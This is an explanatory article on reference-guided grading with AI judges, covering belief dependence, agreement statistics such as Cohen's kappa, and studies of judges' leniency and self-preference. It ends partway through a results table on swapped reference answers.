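# Reference-guided grading and how far it frees an AI judge's verdict from its own beliefs

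## What a reference answer changes in the judge's task

A judge is a language model that grades an answer, called the candidate answer, written by another model or by itself. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers turned to judges because human grading is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they count the words a text shares with a reference text, so they miss correct answers that are worded differently. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge as an attempt to combine the scale of those measures with an expert's closer reading.

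An AI judge that believes a wrong answer is right may pass every candidate answer with the same error. The common safeguard is a reference answer. The person running the evaluation puts it in the judge's prompt as the standard to grade against. A reference answer can itself be wrong. One that somebody has checked and believes is correct is called a gold answer.

### The grading formats

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give an example from elementary arithmetic. Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, and the question is how much he pays. The correct total is $100 + $90 + $90 = $280. One model answered $115 and another $295.

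In single-answer grading, the judge sees the question and one candidate answer, such as $295, and returns a score (often from 1 to 10) or a verdict of correct or incorrect. In pairwise comparison, it sees two candidates and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges often favour the answer in a particular position. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its choice stayed the same in only 65% of cases. They therefore ran each pair twice and counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer both times. A judge can also work from a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry points. For Benjamin's books, a rubric might give a point for each subtotal and one for the total. A rubric can also replace the reference answer, but this has its own difficulties.

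What counts as a mistake depends on the grading format. If $295 and $115 are both wrong, a pairwise judge that prefers $295 has arguably picked the less bad answer, but a single-answer judge that passes $295 has made a mistake. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No Free Labels* by building every pair from one correct and one incorrect answer, which made their pairwise scores comparable with their single-answer scores.

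In reference-guided grading, the judge's prompt includes a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues list it as a third type alongside single-answer grading and pairwise comparison, but it can be combined with either.

### Solving and comparing

Without a reference answer, the judge must work out the right answer and then compare the candidate answer with it. For the $295 answer, that means calculating that the books cost $280 and then seeing that $295 doesn't match. Both steps are easy here, but on a hard question in finance or chemistry, finding the right answer can be most of the work. With a reference answer of $280 in the prompt, the judge should only have to compare the two numbers.

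Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize the difference in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Each question has a set of correct answers, which may be very large because a correct statement has many paraphrases. A judge without a reference has to decide whether the candidate answer belongs to that set, while a judge with a reference has to decide whether the candidate is equivalent, in the context of the question, to one known member of it. They call this second task answer matching.

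Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than checking it directly, but not always. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) containing a cycle. Anyone can check a proposed graph by looking for a cycle. To match it to a reference graph, the judge would have to work out whether two differently drawn graphs are the same, which is harder and, for this question, unnecessary.

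A judge given a reference answer still reads the question and keeps whatever ability it had to solve it, and the wording of the prompt may even call for it to use that ability. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a maths judge receives the question, the reference answer, the model's full response and its extracted final answer. It must decide whether the answer is both scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference. The two conditions coincide when the reference is correct. If the reference for Benjamin's books were mistakenly $295, a candidate answer of $295 would match the reference but be incorrect, and the judge would have to choose which condition to apply. The damage is limited in that system because software first compares the answers symbolically, and the judge sees only those maths problems whose reference answer is a description in words.

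### The first reference-guided judges

Zheng and colleagues turned to reference answers after finding that GPT-4, as a judge, accepted wrong answers to maths and reasoning problems that it could solve. Their main result was still favourable to AI judges. On MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4's pairwise choices agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. But those figures measure agreement about which answer people preferred, across writing and role-play as well as maths.

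In one of these problems, about Benjamin's books, GPT-4 had to compare answers of $115 and $295. It wrote out the three subtotals correctly, but added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295 and declared the second answer accurate. When asked the question alone, it correctly answered 280. It also accepted two wrong answers to a small logic puzzle about fruit prices, although it gave the right answer when asked separately. GPT-4 could solve both problems, but seeing the candidate answers biased its working towards them.

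Zheng and colleagues wrote a step-by-step prompt that told GPT-4 to solve the problem independently before grading, then compare both candidates' answers with its own. This helped, but the candidates' answers were still in the prompt while GPT-4 was solving. When asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, GPT-4 copied the working of a candidate that had miscounted and also arrived at 20. The correct answer is 19, which GPT-4 gave when asked the question alone.

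So they had GPT-4 first answer the question in a separate step, without seeing the candidate answers, and then pasted its answer into the grading prompt as the reference. They tried all three prompts on ten maths questions, showing answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, which made 20 verdicts per prompt. They counted a verdict as a failure if it called an incorrect answer correct.

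| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Compare the two answers for general quality | 14 of 20 |
| Step-by-step | Solve the question, then compare | 6 of 20 |
| Reference-guided | Compare with an answer it had written earlier | 3 of 20 |

The sample is small, with 20 verdicts from only ten questions. The prompts also differ in more than the reference. The default prompt listed creativity, depth and level of detail among other criteria, while the other two listed only correctness and helpfulness, so the narrower instructions may explain some of the fall from 14. The drop from 6 to 3 is a cleaner comparison, but it is a difference of only three verdicts.

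GPT-4, the judge, also wrote the reference answers. Writing a self-generated reference before grading keeps the candidates' answers from influencing the judge's solution, but it adds no knowledge that the judge lacked. If GPT-4, working alone, had calculated Benjamin's total as $295, that figure would have gone into the prompt as the standard, and the judge would have had even more reason to accept the wrong answer. Krumdick and colleagues later did find errors in the GPT-4-written references that come with MT-Bench.

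### Belief dependence

Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, describe the judge as a function that takes a prompt and returns a verdict, where the prompt holds the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write it out with the same three inputs. With *J* for the judge, the verdict is

*v* = *J*(*q*, *r*, *c*)

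where *q* is the question, *r* the reference answer and *c* the candidate answer.

There is no separate place in this formula for what the judge already takes to be true. That is part of its parametric knowledge, which is whatever a model has stored in its weights from training as opposed to what its prompt contains, so it sits inside *J*. It helps to take the relevant piece out and write it as a fourth input, *b*, the answer that the judge itself believes to be right:

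*v* = *J*(*q*, *r*, *c*, *b*)

Belief dependence is then the extent to which *v* would change if *b* changed while *q*, *r* and *c* stayed the same. Since the verdict on a single item either changes or does not, belief dependence over a test set can be expressed as the share of items whose verdict would change. A judge that only compares has a belief dependence of zero.

Benjamin's books show when the difference becomes visible. In every row below the candidate answer is $295.

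| Reference answer | Judge's belief | Verdict from the reference | Verdict from the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $280 | – | Incorrect |
| None | $295 | – | Correct |
| $280 | $280 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| $280 | $295 | Incorrect | Correct |
| $295 | $280 | Correct | Incorrect |

Without a reference answer, the verdict depends entirely on the judge's belief. When the reference and the belief agree, as in the third row, the judge reaches the same verdict whichever it follows, so an outside observer can't tell which it used. An audit that used only gold answers, on questions the judge could solve, would therefore find nothing even if the judge ignored every reference. The last two rows reveal which one the judge followed, because there the reference and the belief disagree. A judge that follows its belief in these rows has overridden the reference. The override is a mistake in the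 fourth row, but it produces the correct grade in the fifth, where the reference is wrong.

Belief dependence is therefore different from error. A judge that correctly believes the total is $280 will grade Benjamin's books correctly without a reference, but its verdict still depends wholly on its belief. A judge with zero belief dependence still needs plenty of stored knowledge to recognize that "two hundred and eighty dollars" and "$280" are the same answer, but its verdict must not depend on its own belief about which answer is right.

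Nobody can set *b* directly, as one can *r*. Writing a different answer into the prompt doesn't change the model's stored belief. Retraining the model might change it, but could also change other abilities that grading needs, and a second model with a different belief will differ from the first in many other ways. Researchers can also only measure *b* indirectly, usually by asking the judge the question without showing it a candidate answer. GPT-4's two totals for Benjamin's books show that a model can give one answer when asked this way and use another while grading.

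Researchers have got round this in two ways. Krumdick and colleagues sort the questions by whether the judge answered them correctly. They had the same models answer the questions and grade the answers, and financial experts marked the finance answers. They then compare how well the judge agrees with the experts on the questions it got right and on those it got wrong. Belief therefore varies between questions, but not on the same question. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder in general, and may be harder to grade for reasons unrelated to belief. Grading the same answers again with a gold answer in the prompt helps to separate the effect of belief from that of difficulty.

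Lee and colleagues instead replace the reference with a deliberately different answer, called a swapped reference, and pair each version with a candidate that matches it and one that does not. The judge and the question stay the same, so a judge that only compares should base its verdicts on whichever reference it is given. A judge that fails to do so might just be bad at the task. To check for this, they also take questions where the judge's own answer differs from the original reference and use that answer as the swapped reference. If the failures disappear when the reference matches the judge's belief, belief is the likely cause.

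### Measuring agreement and error

Both kinds of test need a way to say how well a judge's verdicts match the verdicts of people, or labels that the researchers fixed in advance. The simplest is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but this flatters a judge when most of the candidate answers are correct. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for it. The formula is

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each grader says "correct". A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Negative values mean less agreement than chance.

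The figures in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about statutes, suit a worked example. They are percentages of all answers graded.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of the answers, so *P*ₒ is 0.883. By chance, both would call an answer correct in 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447 of cases and incorrect in 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106, so *P*ₑ is about 0.553. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A judge that called every answer correct would agree with the people 72% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Because chance agreement depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers, kappas from different test sets cannot be compared directly.

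Kappa does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge grades as correct, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers graded this way, here 0.9 / 28.0, or about 3%. A false negative is a correct answer that the judge grades as wrong, and the false negative rate here is 10.8 / 72.0, or 15%. (Some papers give both rates as shares of all answers, which makes them look smaller.) This judge is stricter than the human graders, and *Beyond Case Law* suggests that it may reject answers that fit the facts but leave something out. The direction of error also matters for belief dependence, because a judge that shares a candidate's mistake produces false positives, while one that disbelieves a correct answer produces false negatives.

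Chandak and colleagues use Scott's π, which resembles kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled proportions. For the legal figures above, π is 0.735 and kappa is 0.738. They had a small model answer the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and treated the results of a rule-based answer checker as correct. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached a π of 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference and 0.98 when it only had to match them to one. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 as a matcher, well above DeepSeek-V3's score without a reference. MATH is a favourable case because its answers are mostly short expressions, so it is usually clear whether two of them match.

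## Finding out whether the judge needs a reference

Gold answers are expensive. The financial professionals who wrote the test questions for Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write, clean up and verify each question and its answer. A judge that can already answer the questions correctly may grade well without gold answers, and a developer can check this on a sample of questions before paying for the rest of the answers.

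### Splitting the questions by the judge's own answers

The test has five steps.

1. Take a sample of questions, collect candidate answers from several models, and have people who know the subject grade each one as correct or incorrect.
2. Ask the judge each question on its own, with no candidate answer in the prompt, and have the same people mark what it writes.
3. Have the judge grade the candidate answers without a reference.
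4. Sort the questions into those the judge answered correctly and those it got wrong. Compute Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human graders separately for each group.
5. Add gold answers to the prompt, have the judge grade everything again, and recompute both kappas.

If both kappas are high at step 4, the judge probably doesn't need references on questions like these. If kappa is low on the questions the judge got wrong and rises at step 5, the references are worth providing. If kappa stays low even with gold answers, there is probably some other problem, such as unclear instructions or human graders who disagree among themselves.

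Overall agreement can hide the problem. A judge that can answer 90% of the sample questions has few left to get wrong, so its overall kappa may look fine. It will then do worse when the developer moves on to harder questions.

Krumdick and colleagues ran this test in *No Free Labels* (revised April 2026). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions for it, in 80 two-turn conversations. One question is how a two-year telephone lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000 affects the accounts for the first nine months. (The expense is $7,875, whatever the company has paid so far.) The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the reference answers that came with them.

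Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure", with instructions to mark it incorrect if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues then dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no consensus or settled on "not sure". Their results therefore describe fairly clear cases, and agreement would probably be lower on the responses they dropped.

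Five of the six models also served as judges. The smallest, Gemma 2 2B, was left out because it couldn't keep to the required output format. Each judge graded every item five times, and the majority verdict counted. The judges graded with no reference, with a reference they had generated themselves, and with one written by an expert. The table gives their kappas with the human graders for choosing the correct answer from a pair and for grading a single answer.

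| Judge | Judge's own answer | Pairs: none | Pairs: self | Pairs: expert | Single: none | Single: self | Single: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
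| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement on pairs, measured by kappa, fell from 0.78 on questions it could answer to 0.30 on those it couldn't. Phi-4 did no better than chance on pairs from questions it couldn't answer. Expert references raised kappa in every case, and by much more where the judge's own answer was wrong. For GPT-4o, they narrowed the difference between the two groups from 0.48 to 0.09.

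Some of the single-answer figures look odd. With expert references, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.81 on questions it got wrong but 0.59 on questions it got right. This is probably because other models also did well on the questions GPT-4o could answer, and kappa tends to be lower when nearly all the answers are correct. It is safer to compare figures along a row, where only the reference changes. The margins of error are also wide, at about 0.14 for GPT-4o's single-answer figures on the questions it got wrong.

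References can matter more than the size of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 68%. With expert references, Qwen's kappa on pairs was 0.78 for questions it had answered correctly and 0.63 for those it had failed. Without references, GPT-4o's kappas were 0.78 and 0.30. The two models failed different questions, so these groups don't match exactly, but Krumdick and colleagues also find the small judge ahead when both grade the same responses. Badshah and Sajjad had earlier noticed that, given the reference, models could accurately grade answers to questions they had failed.

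All five judges date from 2024, and current models would fail fewer of these questions. The kappas will be out of date, so anyone using a newer judge has to run the split again, on questions from the subject they want to grade. The subject matters because some answers are easier to check than to find. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), models checked one another's solutions on nine benchmarks. Checking helped most in maths and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where a filled-in grid is quick to verify. On questions of fact, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it, so a judge that passes the test on Sudoku may still need references for chemistry.

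### Difficulty and the mix of answers

The questions a judge fails are harder and usually have more wrong candidate answers. Either difference could lower the judge's score even if its own knowledge had no effect.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the same split for eleven judges and showed how much the mix of answers can matter. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8% on the questions it could answer and 32.7% on the others. The other ten judges showed the same pattern, with gaps of 32 to 56 points.

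These are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted answers that are correct (precision) with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (recall). Consider a judge that knows nothing and accepts every answer. Its recall is 1 and its precision is simply *p*, the proportion of candidate answers that are correct, so

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

This judge never reads the answers, yet it would score 0.89 on a group where 80% of the candidate answers are correct and 0.33 on a group where 20% are. Those scores are almost exactly the same as Llama's.

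All eleven real judges leaned this way, overestimating the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU Pro. When Lin and colleagues separated the correct candidate answers from the wrong ones, the judges generally graded the correct ones more accurately, whether or not they could answer the question themselves. Lin and colleagues conclude that the mix of correct and wrong answers affects the judges' scores more than their ability to answer does.

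The mix of correct and incorrect answers can't explain Krumdick and colleagues' results on pairs. Every pair contained one of each, so a lenient judge had no advantage.

Difficulty is harder to rule out, which is why the test needs step 5. Adding an expert reference doesn't change the question or the candidate answers. If the failed questions were hard to grade for a reason unrelated to knowing the answer, such as long or confusing responses, a reference should have helped only a little. But GPT-4o's kappa on pairs from those questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 with an expert reference, so most of the difficulty came from not knowing the answer.

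*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) offers more direct evidence, because it varies the information given to the judge. On a set of 500 test pairs, a judge with neither a reference nor the relevant knowledge in its prompt reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645. (Balanced accuracy averages the judge's success on correct answers and on wrong ones, so guessing scores 0.5.) Supplying the knowledge, but no reference answer, raised this to 0.852, and supplying the reference answer instead raised it to 0.919. Most of the gain therefore came from supplying missing knowledge. Part of the reference's extra advantage came from simple matching. A correct candidate answer repeated the reference, so the judge could recognize it without understanding it, and the judge wrongly faulted only 4.4% of correct answers.

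Not knowing the answer is still only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues measured how closely a judge's grading follows its answering, question by question. Let *G* be 1 if the judge answers the question correctly, *J* be 1 if it grades the candidate answer correctly, and *A* be 1 if the candidate answer is correct. The plain correlation between *G* and *J* is misleading because *A* affects both: easy questions produce more correct candidate answers, and judges grade correct answers better. They therefore use a partial correlation, which removes the linear influence of *A*:

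*r*(*G*,*J* | *A*) = (*r*(*G*,*J*) − *r*(*G*,*A*) *r*(*J*,*A*)) / √((1 − *r*(*G*,*A*)²)(1 − *r*(*J*,*A*)²))

A value of 0 would mean that, once the candidate's correctness is fixed, knowing whether the judge could answer the question would not help predict whether it graded correctly. Testing the eleven judges on three datasets each gave 33 correlations, of which 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On MMLU Pro the highest was 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the remaining variation in *J*.

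These correlations are low partly because judges often fail to use what they know. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with Benjamin's books. In the table from Krumdick and colleagues, expert references helped every judge even on the questions it could answer, and raised GPT-4o's kappa on those pairs from 0.78 to 0.92. A judge that passes step 2 may therefore still need a reference.

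### Self-generated references

If the judge knows the answer but fails to use it, the easiest remedy is to have it write its own answer first and grade against that. Lin and colleagues recommend this when gold answers are unavailable or too expensive. It raised their partial correlations by about 0.35 on average, leaving 22 of the 33 above 0.5. A developer could then choose a judge by how well it answers questions, which is much easier to measure than how well it grades.

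Krumdick and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Self-generated references raised GPT-4o's kappa on pairs from 0.78 to 0.86 when its own answer was correct, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 when its answer was wrong.

The two results describe the same effect. Suppose a judge compares answers perfectly with its self-generated reference and always follows that reference. For Benjamin's books, where the correct total is $280, it would grade as follows.

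| Judge's own answer, used as the reference | Candidate answer | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $280 | $280 | Correct | Yes |
| $280 | $295 | Incorrect | Yes |
| $295 | $280 | Incorrect | No |
| $295 | $295 | Correct | No |
| $295 | $115 | Incorrect | Yes |

Every verdict is right when the judge's own answer is right. If its answer is wrong, the judge rejects correct answers and accepts answers that repeat its mistake, so it gets a verdict right only when the candidate has made a different mistake. Its verdicts now depend closely on whether its own answer is right, which raises both the partial correlation of Lin and colleagues and the difference that Krumdick and colleagues measure between the two groups of questions. On pairs, that difference grew for all five judges, from 0.48 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.18 to 0.51 for Yi 1.5 34B.

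A self-generated reference sets the reference *r* equal to the judge's belief *b*. The verdict becomes *J*(*q*, *b*, *c*, *b*), and the prompt no longer contains anything independent of that belief. A high correlation between answering and grading ability makes it easier to choose a judge, but it also means that the judge's mistakes in answering carry over into its grades.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the judge is right. Let *a* be the share of questions it answers correctly, and *d* the share of candidate answers on the remaining questions that are wrong in a different way from the judge's own answer. The perfect comparer's accuracy is then

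*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*

With *d* at 0.5, a judge that answers 70% of the questions correctly would grade 85% of the answers correctly, and one that answers 40% correctly would grade 70% correctly. If both could grade 80% correctly without a reference, writing their own answers first would help the first judge and hurt the second. Lin and colleagues found such a threshold on MMLU Pro, where self-generated references helped judges whose own accuracy was above about 50%. They expect the threshold to differ on other datasets and warn that a judge may penalize a correct answer for not matching the judge's own wrong answer.

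The single-answer results are less clear. On questions they had failed, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B agreed slightly more with the human graders when they used their own answers as references (agreement rose from 0.13 to 0.23 and from 0.08 to 0.21, respectively). These changes are about as large as the margins of error. They may also reflect the strict marking, since an answer that failed for one mistake could still contain a lot of correct working.

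Self-generated references therefore suit a judge that can answer nearly all the questions and errs mainly because the candidate's working influences it. They don't help with the questions the judge gets wrong, and without gold answers the developer doesn't know which ones those are. The developer can instead have a person check the judge's answers before using them as references. This takes less work than writing answers from scratch, and the answers that pass become gold answers.

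### Counting the verdicts that change

A developer who doesn't want to mark the judge's own answers can run a simpler test by having the judge grade the same candidate answers with and without a gold answer and counting the verdicts that change.

Kranti and Vajjala did this in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (2026). They first measured how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding one changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though that was the highest figure, not a typical one.

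A reference can change a judge's verdicts without making them more accurate. When the only choices are correct and incorrect, each change either fixes a mistake or introduces one. If 30 out of 100 verdicts change, 25 to agree with the human graders and 5 to disagree, accuracy rises by 20 percentage points. If the split is 15 and 15, accuracy stays the same. Kranti and Vajjala checked a subset of the changes against human grades and found that the changes generally matched them. They advise developers to calibrate a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without references.

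This test also saves human effort. Verdicts that stay the same can't make one version more accurate than the other, so people need to check only the answers whose verdict changed. However, people won't see the answers that the judge grades wrongly both times. The number of changes also doesn't show why the verdicts changed. A judge may have accepted a wrong answer because it believed that answer, or because it accepts most answers.

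There is good evidence for the second explanation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had twelve judges score responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The scores bunched near the top of the scale and varied when the same judge graded the same response again. The paper attributes this to most responses looking strong in isolation. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, found that 60–65% of the mistakes made by its three best judges were wrong answers they had accepted. A judge with this habit would pass $295 for Benjamin's books without any view about the total.

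### Does the judge accept its own mistake?

The split by the judge's own answers therefore shows that verdicts depend on the judge's ability. Belief dependence is a narrower claim, and it isn't true of a judge that accepts any answer to a problem it can't solve. We can tell the two apart by looking at which wrong answers the judge accepts. A judge that believes the books cost $295 should accept that answer more often than $115, while one that just can't solve the problem should accept both equally often.

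Krumdick and colleagues provide a partial test, because their judges graded their own responses as well as those of other models. On average, the judges had a higher false positive rate on their own responses, especially with no reference or a self-generated one. Expert references reduced both the false positives and the difference. But the comparison is flawed for this purpose, because all of a judge's own wrong answers come from questions it failed, while other models' wrong answers include some to questions it could answer. The judge should be better at spotting those errors even if it has no attachment to its own answers.

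Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, removed this flaw by keeping the question the same. They took questions the judge had answered wrongly, paired its answer with a better one from another model, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and recorded the probability that the judge voted for that one. If the judge prefers its own answers, the first probability should be higher.

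The judge's apparent preference for its own answers usually shrank only slightly when the wrong answer came from another model. Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the preference remained. Most of what earlier studies had called self-preference was a general weakness on questions the judge couldn't answer.

On MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, seven of the eleven judges tested had a statistically significant preference for their own answers, and the strongest preferences were mostly among the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer with an average probability of 62%, 19 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. The difference was 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B and close to zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

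Roytburg and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own writing, not whether they favour their own beliefs. If the other model gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the judge might have voted for both versions because it believed that answer. It would then show no preference for its own version, and the test would count its votes as general weakness. The 89.6% may therefore include some belief dependence.

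A check in their appendix helps to separate the two. They repeated the comparison using only replacement answers that made the same error as the judge. If the preference came from believing the answer, it should shrink, because both versions now contain the answer the judge believes. If it came from the judge recognizing its own style or reasoning, it should remain.

The measured preference was lower for five of the eleven judges and higher for six. It fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, as expected if the preference came from the judge's beliefs, but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B. Many of the other changes were too small to mean much. These figures average two question-answering tests with a programming test, where it is less clear what counts as the same error. They also conflict with the main results in places. For example, Gemma-2-27B's average preference is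 negative in the appendix, but its preference is positive on all three tests in the main results. The check doesn't establish that judges in general favour the particular wrong answer they believe, but it is too rough to rule that out.

Lu and colleagues found a pattern that points more towards belief. They measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Among 132 pairings of twelve models, a model accepted more of another's wrong answers when the two tended to write similar solutions, both within and between model families. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would a shared style, because the measure covers the whole solution and compares models over many problems. It doesn't record whether the accepted answer matched the judge's own.

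They also found that the models best at solving problems accepted more of their own remaining mistakes, and that further reasoning training increased this tendency in the two model families they examined. The same models became better at catching other families' mistakes. A stronger judge will thus have fewer false beliefs, but it may be less likely to reject an answer that shares one. Choosing a judge from a different family than the candidates should reduce the number of shared false beliefs, though models from different developers can still make the same mistake.

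A more direct test would use step 2 of the original split. For each question the judge got wrong, it would sort the wrong candidate answers into those that match the judge's own answer and those that don't, then compare the false positive rates. But a wrong answer that the judge gives is likely to be tempting, so any judge might accept it more often. Two judges that made different mistakes can control for this. Suppose one judge's own total for the books is $295, the other's is $115, and both grade both answers. If $295 is more tempting, both judges should accept it more often. If each accepts its own total and rejects the other's, the verdicts depend on the judges' beliefs.

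This version needs many questions on which two judges fail in different ways, and human graders who can tell whether two wrong answers are the same. Multiple-choice questions make the matching easy, since it only requires comparing the judge's letter with the candidate's. For judges that will work with a reference anyway, Lee and colleagues change the reference instead, so they don't need to find such questions.

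## Testing whether the judge follows the reference

Lee and colleagues replace gold reference answers with false ones because, on questions the judge can already answer, a gold reference can't show whether the judge is following it. The judge grades the same candidate answers with each reference. If it only compares the candidates with the reference, it should change its verdicts to match the false one.

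### One question, four pairings

One of their examples asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. The swapped reference is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. Each reference has a matching candidate answer, a full sentence that names the same person. Pairing each reference with each candidate gives four combinations.

| Reference | Candidate answer | Verdict from the reference | Verdict from a belief in Buffon |
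|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect | Correct |

The test treats the third column as the right verdict in every row. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with the reference, whether or not the reference is true. For *N* questions, it is

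ACC(*a*) = (1 / 2*N*) Σᵢ Σₖ 1[*v*ᵢ(*a*, *k*) = *y*(*a*, *k*)]

where *a* says whether the reference is original or swapped, *k* says the same of the candidate, and *v*ᵢ is the judge's verdict on question *i*. The right verdict *y* is "correct" when *a* and *k* are the same and "incorrect" when they differ. The square bracket counts 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 if they don't.

The main measure is the drop in accuracy between the two kinds of reference, which Lee and colleagues call the reference-polarity accuracy gap:

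gap = ACC(original) − ACC(swapped)

Suppose a judge grades both candidates for 100 questions, which makes 200 verdicts with each kind of reference. If 196 are right with the original references and 120 with the swapped ones, the gap is 98% − 60% = 38 percentage points.

The gap doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. Imagine four judges that all know Buffon won, but have different rules for accepting an answer. All four would score 100% with the original reference. With Joyce John II as the reference, they would do this:

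| The judge accepts an answer that | Joyce John II | Buffon | Accuracy with swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches the reference | Accepts | Rejects | 100% |
| is true | Rejects | Accepts | 0% |
| matches the reference and is true | Rejects | Rejects | 50% |
| matches the reference or is true | Accepts | Accepts | 50% |

A score near 50% can therefore come from a judge that is too strict or too lenient, and an auditor needs the accuracy for each pairing to tell which.

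### Building the swaps

The questions come from four public datasets. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine, PopQA covers people and things of varying fame, SciQ covers school science, and FreshQA includes questions about facts that change over time. Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of the first three and 452 from FreshQA.

They made two main kinds of swap. For a random swap, GPT-4o labelled each reference by type, such as person, place or date, and the researchers replaced the reference with another answer of the same type from the same set. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that somebody might really give, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, in place of Buffon. The researchers kept a plausible replacement only if none of the judges believed it was the right answer, and they checked the swaps and candidates by hand.

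The thirteen judges were three of OpenAI's GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. Two of the Qwen models were "thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer.

All the judges used a grading prompt that OpenAI had published with its SimpleQA test. In this prompt, the reference is called the "gold target", and an answer is correct if it contains the important information in that target and doesn't contradict it. The only other grades are "incorrect" and "not attempted". The prompt has no instructions for handling a reference that looks wrong, and no grade for reporting one.

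### Refusing a match and accepting the truth

Random swaps on SciQ produced the largest drops for most judges. The last two columns show how often the judge gave the right verdict on each candidate when the reference was false. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Accepts the matching answer | Rejects the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
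| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
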